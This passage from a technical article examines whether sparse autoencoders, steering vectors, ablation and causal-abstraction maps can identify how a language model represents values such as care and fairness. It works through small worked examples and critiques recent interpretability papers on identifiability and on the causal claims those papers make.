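The recovered factors still depend on the choice of pairs, because sparsity favours factors that change separately across them. Suppose half the pairs change only care, and the other half raise fairness while lowering care by the same amount. Concern, the sum of care and fairness, then changes only in the first half, and fairness changes only in the second. Given these pairs, a Sparse Shift Autoencoder would recover concern and fairness, even though other pairs gave care and fairness in the same network.

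## Sparsity as a substitute for labels

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained on unlabelled activations, so it doesn't need the ratings that a probe requires or the suitably varied pairs of texts that a Sparse Shift Autoencoder requires. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data are not enough to separate the underlying factors without an inductive bias. The sparse autoencoder's inductive bias is the assumption that each text involves only a few of the many concepts a network can represent. If values fit this assumption, a researcher could find out how a network divides them without supplying a list of values.

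### A few entries from a large dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary entries, which are directions of length one in activation space, and b is a constant vector.

Most encoders compute W(x − b) for a learned matrix W and set most of the results to zero. The popular TopK version keeps the k largest. The older ReLU version sets negative results to zero and uses a penalty on the size of the code to remove most of the others. Training adjusts W, D and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses codes with 4,096 entries, 40 of them active at a time, for activations of 768 numbers.

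Sparsity can identify the right axes from individual texts, much as it did from pairs. The table shows how two dictionaries encode four texts in the two-neuron network, each expressing only care or only fairness.

| Text | Activation | Code for care (1, 0) and fairness (1, 1) | Code for concern (1, 0) and fairness (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Care 5 | (5, 0) | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
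| Fairness 1 | (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Fairness 3 | (3, 3) | 0, 3 | 3, 3 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all four activations exactly, but the care dictionary uses one entry per text and the concern dictionary uses an average of 1.5. If the encoder can keep only one entry active, the concern dictionary has to approximate (3, 3) as (3, 0) or (0, 3), so its error rises while the care dictionary's stays at zero.

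The direction of greatest variance among the four points is about (0.95, −0.31), which is neither value's vector, so variance does not identify the values. Sparsity works here because the activations for texts that express a single value lie along that value's vector, forming two lines from the origin instead of a round cloud.

If every text expressed both values, the dictionaries would tie, as the two descriptions did for pairs in which both values changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without additional assumptions, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

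### When only one sparse code fits

With two entries and two neurons, each activation has only one code. With 4,096 entries and 768 neurons it has infinitely many, and even the sparse ones may not be unique. Suppose that the care vector is (1, 0), the loyalty vector is (0, 1), and the dictionary also contains two blends, (1, ½) and (½, 1). (Scaling the blends to length one would only rescale the code.) Then

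(5, 4) = 5·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) = 4·(1, ½) + 2·(½, 1).

Both codes are exact and both use two entries. Someone who knew this dictionary perfectly still couldn't tell which two entries the text involves.

Dictionary learning, the older field that studies this problem, excludes such cases by limiting how much the entries overlap. The simplest condition is a small cosine between any two entries. A stronger one is the restricted isometry property, which requires that for some δ below 1,

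(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most 2k active entries. In other words, decoding roughly preserves the length of a sparse code. If two codes with k active entries each produced the same activation, D would turn their difference into zero. That difference has at most 2k active entries, so the left-hand inequality forces it to be zero too, and the two codes are the same. The dictionary with the two blends fails the condition, because D turns the difference (5, 4, −4, −2) into zero.

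Dictionary entries don't have to be at right angles to satisfy the condition. For a dictionary of two entries, the smallest possible δ is the absolute cosine between them, so care and fairness in the original two-neuron network satisfy the condition with δ = 0.71.

If the dictionary is unknown, the texts must also combine its entries in varied ways. Suppose some texts express care and fairness, and others express fairness and loyalty. In a network with three or more neurons, the activations for each group span a plane, and the two planes intersect along the fairness vector. Any three-entry dictionary that reconstructs both groups using two entries per text must therefore contain that vector. Adding texts that express care and loyalty would determine the other two vectors in the same way.

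An algorithm may not find the answer even when it is unique. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that one standard procedure recovers both the dictionary and the codes, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the procedure starts close to the true dictionary.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by training it twice and comparing the dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is not enough by constructing a dictionary for which any sparse encoder can be replaced by another that is equally sparse and accurate but activates different entries on some inputs. The example with two blends is the smallest case of their construction. The dictionary is extreme because all its entries lie in a space of only k dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that codes need their own test, but not that trained autoencoders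 usually have this fault.

The restricted isometry property would rule the fault out, but nobody can check it on a real dictionary. There are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 entries from 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur, namely the entries active in at least one of two observed texts. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. To measure how far a set S of entries departs from it, they use a quantity that for entries of length one equals

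R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different entries in S. It is zero when the entries are orthogonal.

They then prove that two sparse autoencoders that satisfy this condition have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem makes two main assumptions about the codes:

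- Richness: for every entry, some two texts have that entry and no other in common. For every pair of entries, there are also two texts with no active entries in common, each using one of the pair.
- Diversity: among texts with the same active entries, the strengths vary in all k dimensions and do not lie on a thin slice.

While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean with GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their original diversity assumption was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

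This guarantees only statistical identifiability, meaning that training runs agree with each other, not that they recover the concepts that generated the data. The guarantee also applies only when the reconstruction error is very small. With 40 active entries and activations of length one, the error must be at most about 0.01, even if every other constant is as favourable as possible. In the paper's experiments on the language model Pythia-160M, the errors were about 0.4 (squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18). The stability of real autoencoders therefore has to be tested experimentally.

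### How far training runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on Pythia-160M with the same texts in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the 32,768 entries of one run to those of the other. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same entry in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries were shared, and only 30% were in a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

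Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of words. An entry that clearly seems to represent "fairness" may therefore be missing from another run.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately without learning the same entries as one trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data to a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of entries passed a strict matching test, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

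Entries that differ between runs may still describe the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. The average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The entries that almost never reappeared were concentrated in a region that stayed similar from run to run, which suggests that each run divided the same region differently. The region's effective dimension was roughly 60% of the full space's, so this similarity is weaker evidence than it would be for a region of only a few dimensions. But in artificial data where the true features were known, the autoencoders also recovered the shared subspace and not the individual features.

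If a network arranged Schwartz's values in a circle on a plane, different runs could find the same plane but divide it along different directions. However, the unstable entries in GPT-2 mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them barely affected reconstruction. Stable entries more often had broader meanings, so entries for values might be among the more stable.

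### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues tried to improve stability with three changes to the TopK design. They allowed negative numbers in the code, because ordinary autoencoders often needlessly use separate entries for a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty based on R(S), so that entries likely to be active together would overlap less. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

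On artificial data with 4,096 known entries in random directions, the combination raised the mean cosine between entries matched across runs from 0.61 to above 0.99. The overlap between codes (the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.11 to above 0.99.

Results on Pythia-160M were much less tidy:

| Version | Squared reconstruction error | Cosine of matched entries | Overlap between codes |
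|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative numbers allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative numbers helped most, and adding the other two changes reduced both measures of stability in the table. The full version rebuilt activations best but was slightly less stable than plain TopK by these measures, although the sizes of the numbers in its codes were more similar across runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck at different solutions. All four versions located known concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909, so a standard test of usefulness would not have revealed the differences in stability.

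Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, removes the encoder. It searches for a sparse code for each activation in 30 small steps. It then corrects the sizes of the active numbers, which the sparsity penalty makes too small, and updates the dictionary. Another penalty keeps dictionary entries that are active together from becoming too similar. At the largest dictionary size, training takes about ten times as much compute as training a TopK autoencoder.

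The tests used artificial data in 16 settings, which varied in the number of true dictionary entries, from 3,072 to 12,288, and in how much more common some entries were than others. ConSDL recovered the true dictionary and codes almost perfectly in every setting, while the TopK version did well only in the easier ones. When all entries were equally common, the mean cosine similarity between the TopK version's entries and the true ones fell from 0.98 for the smallest dictionary to 0.18 for the largest.

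On activations from two small language models and two image models, the entries from different ConSDL runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had a mean correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six existing methods, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing method on each measure.

In the artificial data, methods that gave similar results across runs also tended to recover the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Agreement between runs may be weaker evidence in real networks, because the simulation activated every entry independently. When values are correlated, different runs can produce the same blend of them.

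### The most common features come first

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about sparse autoencoders. They assume that a network builds each activation from at most K features on a fixed list, and that the features' vectors satisfy a version of the left-hand isometry inequality. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in strength. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per text. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some texts.

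Real dictionaries may be too small to hold every feature, and they fit activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary can still recover the most common features, provided that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. The proof covers only features whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features left out of the dictionary. A value that texts seldom express could therefore be missing from a dictionary even if it strongly influences the network's choices.

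Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. Autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries were trained on 90 million texts. About 70% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of entries matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

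These results are compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found. Their criterion was stricter because it also compared encoder vectors, and they used larger dictionaries, which probably contained more rare features. But Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of language models, where researchers usually look for values.

### A broad value that contains a narrower one

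The theorem about common features assumes that no feature always accompanies another. Values may well break this rule. Loyalty to friends is a form of benevolence, so a network might activate benevolence in every text that expresses such loyalty. Let the vectors be (1, 0) for benevolence and (0, 1) for loyalty to friends. A text with three units of benevolence and two of loyalty has the activation

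3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = 5·(1, 0) + 2·(−1, 1) = (3, 2).

The second description adds the strength of loyalty to the strength of benevolence and changes the direction of the loyalty vector to compensate. It fits every text and has the same active entries as the first description on each one, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either.

Peng and colleagues prove that in families of one broad feature and two narrow ones, a large enough dictionary can still recover which texts activate each feature. A researcher could learn which texts involve benevolence, but would remain uncertain about how strongly they involve it and about the direction of the loyalty vector.

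Sparsity can also favour the wrong answer. Suppose that whenever loyalty to friends is present, benevolence is present to the same degree. Two units of each give (2, 2), which takes two entries in the true dictionary but only one in a dictionary that contains (1, 1). The sparser dictionary also contains (1, 0), which looks like benevolence but has a coefficient of zero in every text about loyalty to friends, even though benevolence is present in those texts.

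Researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrow entry has absorbed part of the broad one. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an entry for words that start with L, which may fail to activate on "lion" because a separate entry for that word is already active. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures absorption in entries for first letters and reports more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders.

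A related failure is feature splitting, in which several narrow entries in a larger dictionary replace one broad entry in a smaller one. Peng and colleagues explain it with pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has room for one entry, that entry covers all pets. If it has room for two, the most efficient entries are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", which leaves no entry that responds to pets in general. With three, pets, dogs and cats can each have their own entry.

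Peng and colleagues found this pattern with words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 entries, the "a" entry activated on at least 88% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 entries, it still activated on all the "ah" words but on only 24% of the "ab" words. With 131,072 entries, it activated on at least 93% of the words in every group. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries per text as the largest. They therefore attribute much of the splitting to overly strict sparsity, which may also explain why *A is for Absorption* found that wider dictionaries were worse.

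Benevolence could disappear in the same way if a dictionary had entries for benevolence towards friends and towards family but none for benevolence itself. A researcher who saw only that dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network lacks the broader concept. Greater stability would not determine how finely to divide a value either. In an image model, one entry for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies.

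### Texts that engage many values

Single sentences may be sparse enough, since few of the value-laden sentences in Yeste and Rosso's test set expressed more than one value. Longer texts are harder because a moral dilemma, for example, typically involves several conflicting values. Values also share the active entries with everything else an activation encodes, such as topic, grammar and tone. If k is too small to represent all of this, an autoencoder can save entries by merging values that often occur together.

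A general moral signal would cause a different problem. Suppose a network activates "moral concern" for every text that expresses any value. Any two texts about fairness then also share moral concern, so no two texts overlap in fairness alone, and the richness assumption fails. At best, the texts could be used to identify the plane that contains fairness and moral concern, but not the two directions themselves, because many pairs of axes span that plane.

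Such a signal would also be active very often in a collection of moral texts, which conflicts with the idea that each entry is rarely active. Researchers cannot simply discard frequently active entries as errors, because *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them reflect meaningful structure in the model.

No known experiment has tested any of this on values. The studies of stability compare whole dictionaries, and the tests of broad and narrow features use first letters, places and species. Nobody appears to have measured whether an entry for fairness reappears across training runs, or whether an entry for benevolence stays active in texts about loyalty to friends. The second test would require texts labelled for both values, so researchers would still need labels to check the entries found through sparsity.

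## What steering and ablation can establish

Researchers often check a direction by intervening on it. They add a "fairness" vector to a model's activations while it runs, get fairer answers, and conclude that the model represents fairness along that vector. This conclusion combines three claims:

1. Adding the vector makes answers fairer than they would otherwise have been.
2. The vector works through the encoding of fairness that the model uses in ordinary runs.
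3. That encoding concerns fairness alone, and no different vector would pass the same test.

A steering experiment can establish the first claim if it includes an unsteered comparison. The other two claims need more evidence, and some of it is hard to get.

### The causal ladder

In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues sort claims about network internals by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their worked example is refusal, but the same reasoning applies to fairness.

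| Rung | Question about a fairness direction | What a positive result justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the score along the direction predict whether an answer is fair? | Fairness is decodable at this layer | Whether the model uses the direction |
| Intervention | Does adding the vector change how fair the answers are? | Adding it here changes fairness on the tested prompts | Whether this is the model's own encoding of fairness, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
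| Counterfactual | In this one dilemma, would the model have advised an equal split if the activation had been different? | The change would have altered this answer | Whether the same holds for other dilemmas |

A study's estimand is the exact quantity that would answer its question, such as the average change in the share of equal splits over 1,000 dilemmas. Its intervention class is the set of manipulations that its claim covers, such as adding any multiple of a fairness vector to the last token's activation at layer 16. Two papers can both report that "the fairness vector works" even though they have different estimands, as when one measured a classifier's score on news articles and the other measured advice about inheritances.

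Counterfactual claims have the strictest requirements. In Pearl's three-step method, the researcher infers the hidden conditions behind the observed run, changes the variable of interest, and predicts the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues note that standard activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another text, performs only the second step. They conclude that most claims about networks that are described as counterfactual are actually interventional.

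The prompt, the weights and the random draws that select each word determine a language model's whole run, so an experimenter can repeat the run under the same conditions with one activation altered and see what that changes. This doesn't by itself show whether the model would have advised an equal split if it had cared more about fairness. To answer that, the experimenter must already know which activation corresponds to caring more about fairness and nothing else, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

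### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For small steering strengths α, they approximate the model's token scores for a prompt x as

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x) + α·J(x)v.

Here o(x) lists the unsteered scores, and v is the steering vector. J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each token's score changes when each neuron changes slightly. If some vector v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0, then

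J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors that J(x) turns into zero form its null space, which has d − rank(J) dimensions for activations of d numbers. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer the model identically.

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, it computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and used this as a steering vector in the middle layer. It then added a random unit vector orthogonal to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting texts for the trait.

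Adding random vectors made little difference. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores) was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

A second experiment compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but Cohen's d between the texts the two vectors produced never exceeded about 0.25. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent in practice.

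### Is there a null space?

The proof has a gap. The paper defines vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt. The Jacobian changes with the prompt, but the proof defines a single null space without reference to the prompt and applies it to all prompts.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers use only the first for questions about strangers and only the second for questions about family. Adding (0, 1) to the layer's activations changes only the answers about family, and adding (1, 0) changes only the answers about strangers. Each kind of prompt has a one-dimensional null space, but the two share only the zero vector. With thousands of varied prompts, the shared null space could contain only the zero vector even if each prompt had a large one.

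Even for a single prompt, the null space of the Jacobian might contain only zero. This happens when the rank equals the number of neurons, which is possible because the Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every neuron, and Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical sizes of about 50,000 tokens and 2,000 to 8,000 neurons. They acknowledge this and appeal instead to the effective rank, which ignores directions whose effect is small. But a large enough multiple of a vector in one of those directions can still change the output.

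They measured the effective rank of the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not that of the Jacobian, and found 57 to 63 dimensions for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen. A covariance matrix computed from 200 activations has a rank of at most 200, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have looked empty regardless of how the network used them. (The paper reports null fractions of about 94% for Llama and 86 to 88% for Qwen, but its own formula gives about 99% and 93 to 94%.) More importantly, the covariance measures how activations vary, while the Jacobian measures how the output responds to changes in them, and a model may respond strongly to a change that never occurs in ordinary text. In the limitations section, they concede that they did not verify that the two null spaces coincide.

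Another of its experiments suggests that they don't. This time the random vectors were as long as the steering vector, and the experiment compared the scores of all possible next tokens. In Qwen, steering for formality moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the random orthogonal vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. A vector in the null space would have left the scores almost unchanged.

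Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the orthogonal vector to the steering vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the size of the second. But simple geometry predicts this even without a null space. If the steering vector v and a random vector both have length L and are nearly at right angles, the distance between them is about √2·L, while adding an orthogonal vector of length L moves v by only L. A network equally sensitive in every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, roughly as expected if the steering vector simply moved the scores more than a random vector does.

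### One score cannot identify a vector

The paper's conclusion still holds for the way researchers usually test steering, for a simpler reason. Suppose the only outcome is the average fairness score over a set of test prompts. For small changes, steering changes that average by

α·(r·v),

where r lists how much the average responds to each neuron. Any vector at right angles to r can be added to v without changing the result. There are d − 1 dimensions of such vectors, even if the Jacobian has full rank for every prompt.

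In the two-neuron network, adding (1, 1), (0, 1) or (5, 1) raises fairness by 1, while care changes by 0, −1 and 4 respectively. An experimenter who scores only fairness can't distinguish the three vectors.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any particular readout, so it should hardly affect formality even if it changes much else in the text. This explains why the vectors can differ little in trait scores but greatly in token scores. One trait score is therefore a weak test of a vector, since vectors with similar scores may still affect the model differently.

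### The missing baseline

Similar effects from two steering vectors are informative only if the vectors have an effect, because two vectors that did nothing would produce even more similar results. If steering raised formality by a Cohen's d of 1.5 over unsteered text, a difference of 0.12 between the vectors would be minor. If it raised formality by only 0.15, the same difference would be nearly as large as the whole effect.

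Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction, but all their reported effect sizes compare one steered text with another. The unsteered model appears only as the zero-strength point on graphs of steering strength and in the comparison of token scores. The token scores show that steering changed the output, but not that it made the text more formal or more truthful.

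The unsteered baseline matters most for the pair of vectors with a cosine of −0.54, from Llama's sentiment experiment. The sign of a vector found by principal component analysis is arbitrary, so the cosine could as well have been +0.54. Steering with the reversed vector should have the opposite effect on sentiment, if the vector has a substantial effect. Testing both signs against unsteered text would show whether the two methods had found equivalent vectors or whether neither had changed sentiment much.

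Agreement was also weaker in some other tests. With 50 random directions per trait, the mean Cohen's d was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across prompt types, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers. That may be right, but classifiers too noisy to detect a difference reliably can't establish equivalence either.

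### Routes that the model does not normally use

Even a strong and specific effect may not come from the model's own encoding of fairness. Suppose the network has a third neuron that is zero for all ordinary text, but later layers make equal splits more likely whenever it is positive. Adding a vector along this neuron would make the advice fairer, even though the model doesn't use the neuron to represent fairness. A difference of means over ordinary texts would not find this vector, because the neuron is zero for all of them, but a search for the vector that best changes the output could find it.

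Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this ambiguity in 2024, as Lin and Liu (2026) recount in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Patching the direction that seemed to represent a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace. The effect was therefore not unique to the direction the experimenters had identified.

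Directional ablation addresses part of this problem because it only removes a component of the model's activations during ordinary runs. Removing the unused third neuron would not change any answers. If ablating a direction makes the model's ordinary advice less fair, the model was relying on something along that direction.

The standard formula removes the part of the activation that lies along a vector u of length one:

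h′ = h − (h·u)u.

In the two-neuron network, ablating the fairness direction (1, 1)/√2 turns (c + f, f) into (c/2, −c/2). The fairness readout now gives −c/2 instead of zero. All trace of the original fairness is gone, but a caring text now registers as unfair. The formula assumes right angles, and the care and fairness vectors are not at right angles. A clean ablation needs both the fairness vector v and the fairness readout r, scaled so that r·v = 1:

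h′ = h − (r·h)v.

Subtracting f·(1, 1) from (c + f, f) gives (c, 0), which leaves care unchanged and sets fairness to zero. If ablating a "fairness" direction also makes the model less caring, the cause could be a shared representation or the wrong ablation formula.

An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous. Lin and Liu point out that the concept may be spread across a representation that the ablation only partly removed. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists this self-repair among the obstacles to getting clean information from interventions. Steering can show that a vector is sufficient to change an answer, but the vector may still not be necessary for the answers the model ordinarily gives, which is what ablation tests.

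### If any map is allowed

Adding a vector and removing a direction both assume that the network encodes the value linearly. A researcher who finds no suitable direction may suspect a curved encoding and look for it with a more flexible method, using causal abstraction as a framework.

The researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "work out which option is fairest, then recommend it". An alignment map then rewrites each activation in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate result. The researcher runs the network on two dilemmas, swaps those coordinates between the runs, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

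Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
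- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The map can work like a lookup table. Since each text has its own activation, the map can match the activation to its text, look up the intermediate result the algorithm would compute for that text, and store it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the map must return an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that one exists.

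Suppose a model always recommends equal splits. It could do this by computing which option is fair or by computing which option will cause the fewest complaints. If both algorithms recommend equal splits in every dilemma, an unrestricted search can find either one in the network, so it could find a fairness variable in a model that only minimizes complaints.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. They still found maps that aligned an algorithm for the task with smaller models that couldn't do it, and with randomly initialised models of every size. The alignment was 100% accurate in the random models.

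The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. In a separate task, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy even with a flexible map, apparently because the map was still not flexible enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

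The other argument for linear maps is that they have worked so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. But few researchers had looked with nonlinear tools, which can find almost any variable researchers look for.

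*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are less prone to this but fail on tasks that need more flexible maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree perfectly under matching interventions, this does not show where the network represents each variable.

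For values, the most useful safeguards are to fix the type of map in advance, test it on new topics, and run the same search on a randomly initialised network. If the search also finds "fairness" in the random network, the result comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

### Every value against every outcome

Most steering experiments test whether a value's vector raises that same value, such as whether a fairness vector raises fairness. A stronger test steers with each value's vector in turn and measures every value each time. The results form a matrix with one row per intervention and one column per outcome. The invented figures below show the percentage-point change, relative to the unsteered model, in how often a model chooses the option that favours each value.

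| Vector added | Care | Fairness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +20 | +4 | 0 |
| Fairness | +18 | +22 | −1 |
| Loyalty | +1 | +2 | +15 |
| Random, same length | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The fairness vector passes the usual test because it raises fairness by 22 points and a random vector does not. But it also raises care almost as much, as the rest of its row shows.

The model may still represent the two values separately. If the effects add up, subtracting 0.9 times the care vector from the fairness vector gives a vector that changes care by 18 − 18 = 0, fairness by 22 − 3.6 = 18.4, and loyalty by −1. The original fairness vector was partly a care vector, perhaps because the fair example texts were also kinder, and the matrix shows how much of the care vector to subtract. The experimenter should then test the corrected vector on new dilemmas, since the effects may not add up exactly.

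If the vectors all acted through one general moral signal, the care, fairness and loyalty rows would be multiples of the same row, say +18, +20 and +15. Any combination of the vectors that cancelled the effect on care would then cancel the other two effects as well. Separate control requires the rows to be linearly independent by a margin larger than the noise, which is possible even when the off-diagonal numbers are large. Mittal and colleagues' ratio of on-target to off-target change summarises one row in a single number, but it can't show whether combining vectors would cancel the off-target changes. Experiments that ablate a general moral direction, or that steer with one value and measure another, provide more of the matrix's entries.

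The dilemmas have to put values in conflict. If the caring option is always also the fair one, the columns for care and fairness will be identical whatever the model represents. The scoring has to distinguish the values too, because a judge who rates every caring answer as fair will produce the same pattern. Repeating the matrix with ablation would show whether the model relies on each direction, and repeating it with negative steering would show whether the effects reverse.

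The full matrix narrows the choice of vectors but does not make it unique. With ten outcomes and 4,096 neurons, there are at least 4,086 dimensions along which a small change has no average effect on any measured value, though it might change the output's tone or factual content. The test also depends on which values are listed, since "concern" and fairness would pass it in the two-neuron network just as care and fairness do.

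### Stating the assumptions

Since no experiment removes every alternative, some researchers want papers to state what they assume. Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to explain what makes the effect identifiable. They propose five rules for papers on network internals:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
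2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

Calling a vector a representation of fairness would assume that the contrasting texts used to derive it differ in fairness and not in care. Researchers could test this assumption by having readers rate the texts on both values. If it failed, the paper could claim only that the vector raises fairness and perhaps care.

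Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Five treated a performance measure, such as the size of an intervention's effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what would justify doing so, and three more did this in part. In a second audit, two coders found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of those papers used performance measures in the same way, depending on how strictly disagreements between the coders were resolved.

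The second audit is weak evidence. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they were very unlikely to find a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. The first audit examined main texts, but it used a single coder and a hand-picked sample.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method reached, or 47.0% when conventional phrases such as "the circuit" were excused. Language models coded the claims under a scheme that treated "encodes" as counterfactual, although many researchers use the word to mean only "is decodable from". The result therefore measures how often the wording could mislead readers, not how many findings are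 wrong.

Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could fail. They also consider the view that this work is engineering and not causal science, and answer that engineers can avoid the rules by not making causal claims.

### Whether useful control is enough

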